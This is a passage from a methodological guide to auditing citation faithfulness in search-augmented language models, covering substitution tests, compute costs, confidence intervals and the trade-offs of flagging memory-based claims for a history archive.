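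The researchers also gave Luna a simulated search tool with ten fixed results per question. With this tool, only 9.9% of runs ended without Luna opening a page, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of prompts. An auditor who rebuilds a product from its model and a search tool may therefore measure behavior that the product's users never see. The answer format also affects results. In a test without search, requiring a fixed final line for automatic grading lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points.

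Search logs may be incomplete, which limits their use in an audit. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 14,000 answers from commercial models with search. The logs showed no page visits for 24% of GPT-4o's answers and 34% of Gemini's. If the logs were complete, none of these answers could have a faithful web citation. But 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its logs, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI discloses only some of the pages the model visits.

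Comparing the wording of an answer and a cited page doesn't show whether the model used the page, because a page that happens to agree with what the model remembers will also share words with the answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, scored how much cited pages influenced answers, using the position and number of citations and the overlap in wording. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, while those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. The researchers warn that the score isn't causal.

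An auditor can get more control by building an agent on a commercial model and saving everything it reads. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 on 129 everyday questions. They changed one thing in the saved record, such as the order of two documents, and had the model write its final answer again. In the original runs, the agent cited 85.1% of top-ranked results and 42.8% of fifth-ranked ones. But moving a document above a competitor that supported the same fact raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points in one experiment and 0.0 in another. The gap in the original runs is probably large because search engines put better pages first. The study measured which source the model cited, not which one it used. To test use, an auditor could run a substitution test on the same kind of saved record.

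### Support first, then the question, then the test

The archive runs an open model, so its auditor can use any of the tests. The auditor first checks whether each cited passage supports its claim, which takes one reading per claim. An unsupported citation is a defect whether or not the model used the passage. Automatic checkers handle dates badly, so the auditor also searches each cited passage for the claim's dates and numbers, then reads the failures by hand. Walters and colleagues sensibly let a language model pass a citation but let only a person fail one on a matter of judgment. The cited passages support 1,380 of the archive's 1,500 claims (92%).

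Next, the auditor decides what to ask about reliance, which determines the test. The archive wants to know whether a corrected date will appear in the answer, so it needs a substitution test. If it were withdrawing a document, it would need a removal test, and if it suspected that the model chooses citations by matching words, it would need a planting test.

For the substitution test, the auditor replaces a date, number or name in all five passages with a plausible false one and has the model answer again. The auditor can do this for 1,250 of the claims. In 250 cases the new answer gives both values or neither, which leaves 1,000 claims with a label.

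| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passage supports the claim | 840 | 85 | 925 |
| Cited passage does not support the claim | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A support check alone would give a support rate of 92.5% and miss the 85 supported claims that kept their original values. The 60 claims in the bottom left are also worth reading. The model took their values from the passages but cited the wrong passage or attached a date to the wrong event. The archive might fix these errors with a better prompt.

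The 840 claims can't all be counted as faithfully cited, because the auditor edited every passage, not just the cited one. Suppose the cited passage was the only one that contained the value for 600 of them. For these claims, the model's answer depended on the passage it cited. For the other 240, at least one other passage stated the same fact, so the test can't show which one the model used.

### What the tests cost

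A scoring pass runs the model once over an existing answer to compute that answer's probability. A regeneration uses the model to generate a new answer, one token at a time.

| Test | Per answer | For 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on five passages | 6 scoring passes | 3,000 |
| Every combination of the five passages | 32 scoring passes | 16,000 |
| ContextCite with 64 random deletions | 64 scoring passes | 32,000 |
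| Removing each passage, with four new answers each time | 20 regenerations | 10,000 |
| Substitution | 1 regeneration per fact (2.5 on average) | 1,250 |

With five passages, leave-one-out scores the answer in six forward passes, one with all the passages and five with a different passage removed each time. Each forward pass gives the probability of every token in the answer, so these six cover all its claims. The auditor should add a seventh with no passages to see what the model can produce from memory.

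Abbas and colleagues used 64 random deletions per claim with ContextCite. Five whole passages can be kept or deleted in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, so an auditor can run all 32 and get exact Shapley values. Drawing 64 at random would repeat many combinations and still give an approximation. Random deletions make sense when the auditor wants to score individual sentences, because 30 sentences have about a billion combinations.

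The number of runs is a poor guide to total computation. Abbas and colleagues estimate that regenerating an answer takes on the order of 100 times as much computation as their detector, which needs two scoring passes. By that estimate, the 1,250 regenerations need several times as much computation as the 32,000 scoring passes. Removing passages and generating new answers takes even more. The 20 regenerations assume four reruns per passage, as in *Did the Model Use That?* That paper notes that passages that matter only in combination would need further runs. The auditor also has to read the edited passages for clues that reveal the original value, which may take longer than all the computing.

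### Controls, intervals and sample size

If a service samples its answers, some will change even when the passages are not edited. The auditor therefore reruns the 500 questions with the original passages. If 50 of the 1,250 values change or disappear in the rerun, about 50 of the 250 undetermined cases would have occurred anyway, and the edits probably caused the rest.

Citations may vary more between runs than facts do. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from identical records, the model changed whether it cited a given document in 15% of them. They estimate that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variance in their results. If so, generating every answer twice would cut the variance by 22.5%, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. An auditor who can do more runs should mostly use them for new questions, with enough repeats to measure the randomness.

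The claims in one answer share the same passages and the same run of the model, so they aren't independent. If the auditor treats the 1,000 labelled claims as independent, the 95% interval for the 10% rate is 8.1% to 11.9%. If claims from the same question always got the same label, there would be only 500 independent observations, and the interval would be 7.4% to 12.6%. Khan and Bhuyan account for this by drawing whole questions at random with replacement and recomputing the result, which they repeat 2,000 times. They then report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They use the same draw for the edited and unedited runs, so each question remains its own control.

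The auditor should also state the smallest change the audit could detect. For two samples of *n* independent questions and a rate *p*, the change that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 95% confidence level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 500, this is 5.3 points. If the archive changed its prompt and the auditor repeated the audit on new questions, the rate would have to fall by about half before the auditor could expect to notice. Reusing the same questions would usually allow the auditor to detect smaller changes.

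The archive needs separate figures for questions about national and local history. Suppose the model drew 80 of the 500 labelled claims about national history from memory (16%), but only 20 of the 500 about local history (4%). The overall rate of 10% matches neither, and it depends on the auditor's decision to sample the two equally. If 90% of the questions people actually ask are about local history, the rate they experience is closer to 5%.

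The auditor should also report how many questions were excluded before the test. Khan and Bhuyan started with 499 questions from Natural Questions. Their baseline model answered 350 of them and followed the required citation format in 315, so their rate for that dataset is based on 63% of the questions.

### When to flag claims

The archive could put a warning on claims that probably came from memory. As with the detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested, this is worthwhile only if the share of warnings that are correct exceeds 1 / (1 + *c*), where *c* is how many times worse it is to miss a memory claim than to put a warning on a claim that didn't come from memory.

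If a detector catches 50 of the 100 memory claims and 30% of its flags are correct, it has raised about 167 flags, 117 of them wrong.

| | Cost if *c* = 1 | Cost if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No flags (100 missed) | 100 | 300 |
| Flags (50 missed, 117 false) | 50 + 117 = 167 | 150 + 117 = 267 |

Flagging does harm when the two errors are equally bad, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25 and flagging helps. Flagging breaks even when *c* is about 2.3.

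These averages hide a difference in precision between the two kinds of question. Suppose the detector catches half of the memory claims in each set and wrongly flags 13% of the others. It then makes 40 correct flags and 55 wrong ones for national history (42% correct), and 10 correct flags and 62 wrong ones for local history (14% correct). With *c* = 3, flagging only the national-history claims saves 65, compared with 33 for flagging both. A detector's precision depends on how common memory claims are, so an auditor can't take it from a published study or from a different part of the same service.

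Someone at the archive has to choose *c*, because no test can determine it. A wrong founding date matters less in a school essay than in a legal dispute over land.

### What a report may claim

For the archive, the auditor could write: "We replaced a fact in all five passages with a plausible false one and asked each question again. The service kept the original fact in 10% of 1,000 labelled claims (95% interval 7.4% to 12.6%). The rate was 16% for national history and 4% for local history. Another 250 claims gave no clear result, and 250 more contained nothing we could replace." With the unclear claims included, the rate over 1,250 claims would be 8% if none of them came from memory and 28% if all of them did. The report should give this range, the exact prompt, and how far the false dates were from the true ones.

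This answers the archive's question fairly directly, since roughly one answer in ten might keep an old date after a correction. It doesn't show that 10% of the citations are unfaithful, because the model may have taken some of the 100 claims from the passages in the original run and rejected the false value only when it saw the edit. It also doesn't show that the other 90% are faithful, because 60 of those 900 claims lack support and another 240 can't be traced to the cited passage.

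It's tempting to compare the 10% with published rates, and the three most prominent ones seem to form a ranking.

| Rate | Source | What the model did | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Wallat and colleagues | Cited a relevant passage after the researchers pasted the answer's words into it | 476 trials in which the original statement reappeared |
| 14% | Khan and Bhuyan | Moved its citation to a passage with four pasted words | 371 claims from Natural Questions |
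| 8% | Abbas and colleagues | Kept a number that the researchers had replaced in the passages | 426 labelled claims from ASQA |

The 14% and the 8% come from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference between them can't mean that one system is more faithful than another. A model could do badly on the planting test and perfectly on the substitution test, or the reverse.

The order also depends on the researchers' choices. The 8% rises to 16.3% if the false dates are more than a century off, and the 14% falls to 2.9% on questions about web pages. The 57% comes from a test with no unedited control. To compare the archive's service with another one, the auditor would have to test both with the same questions, passages and edits.
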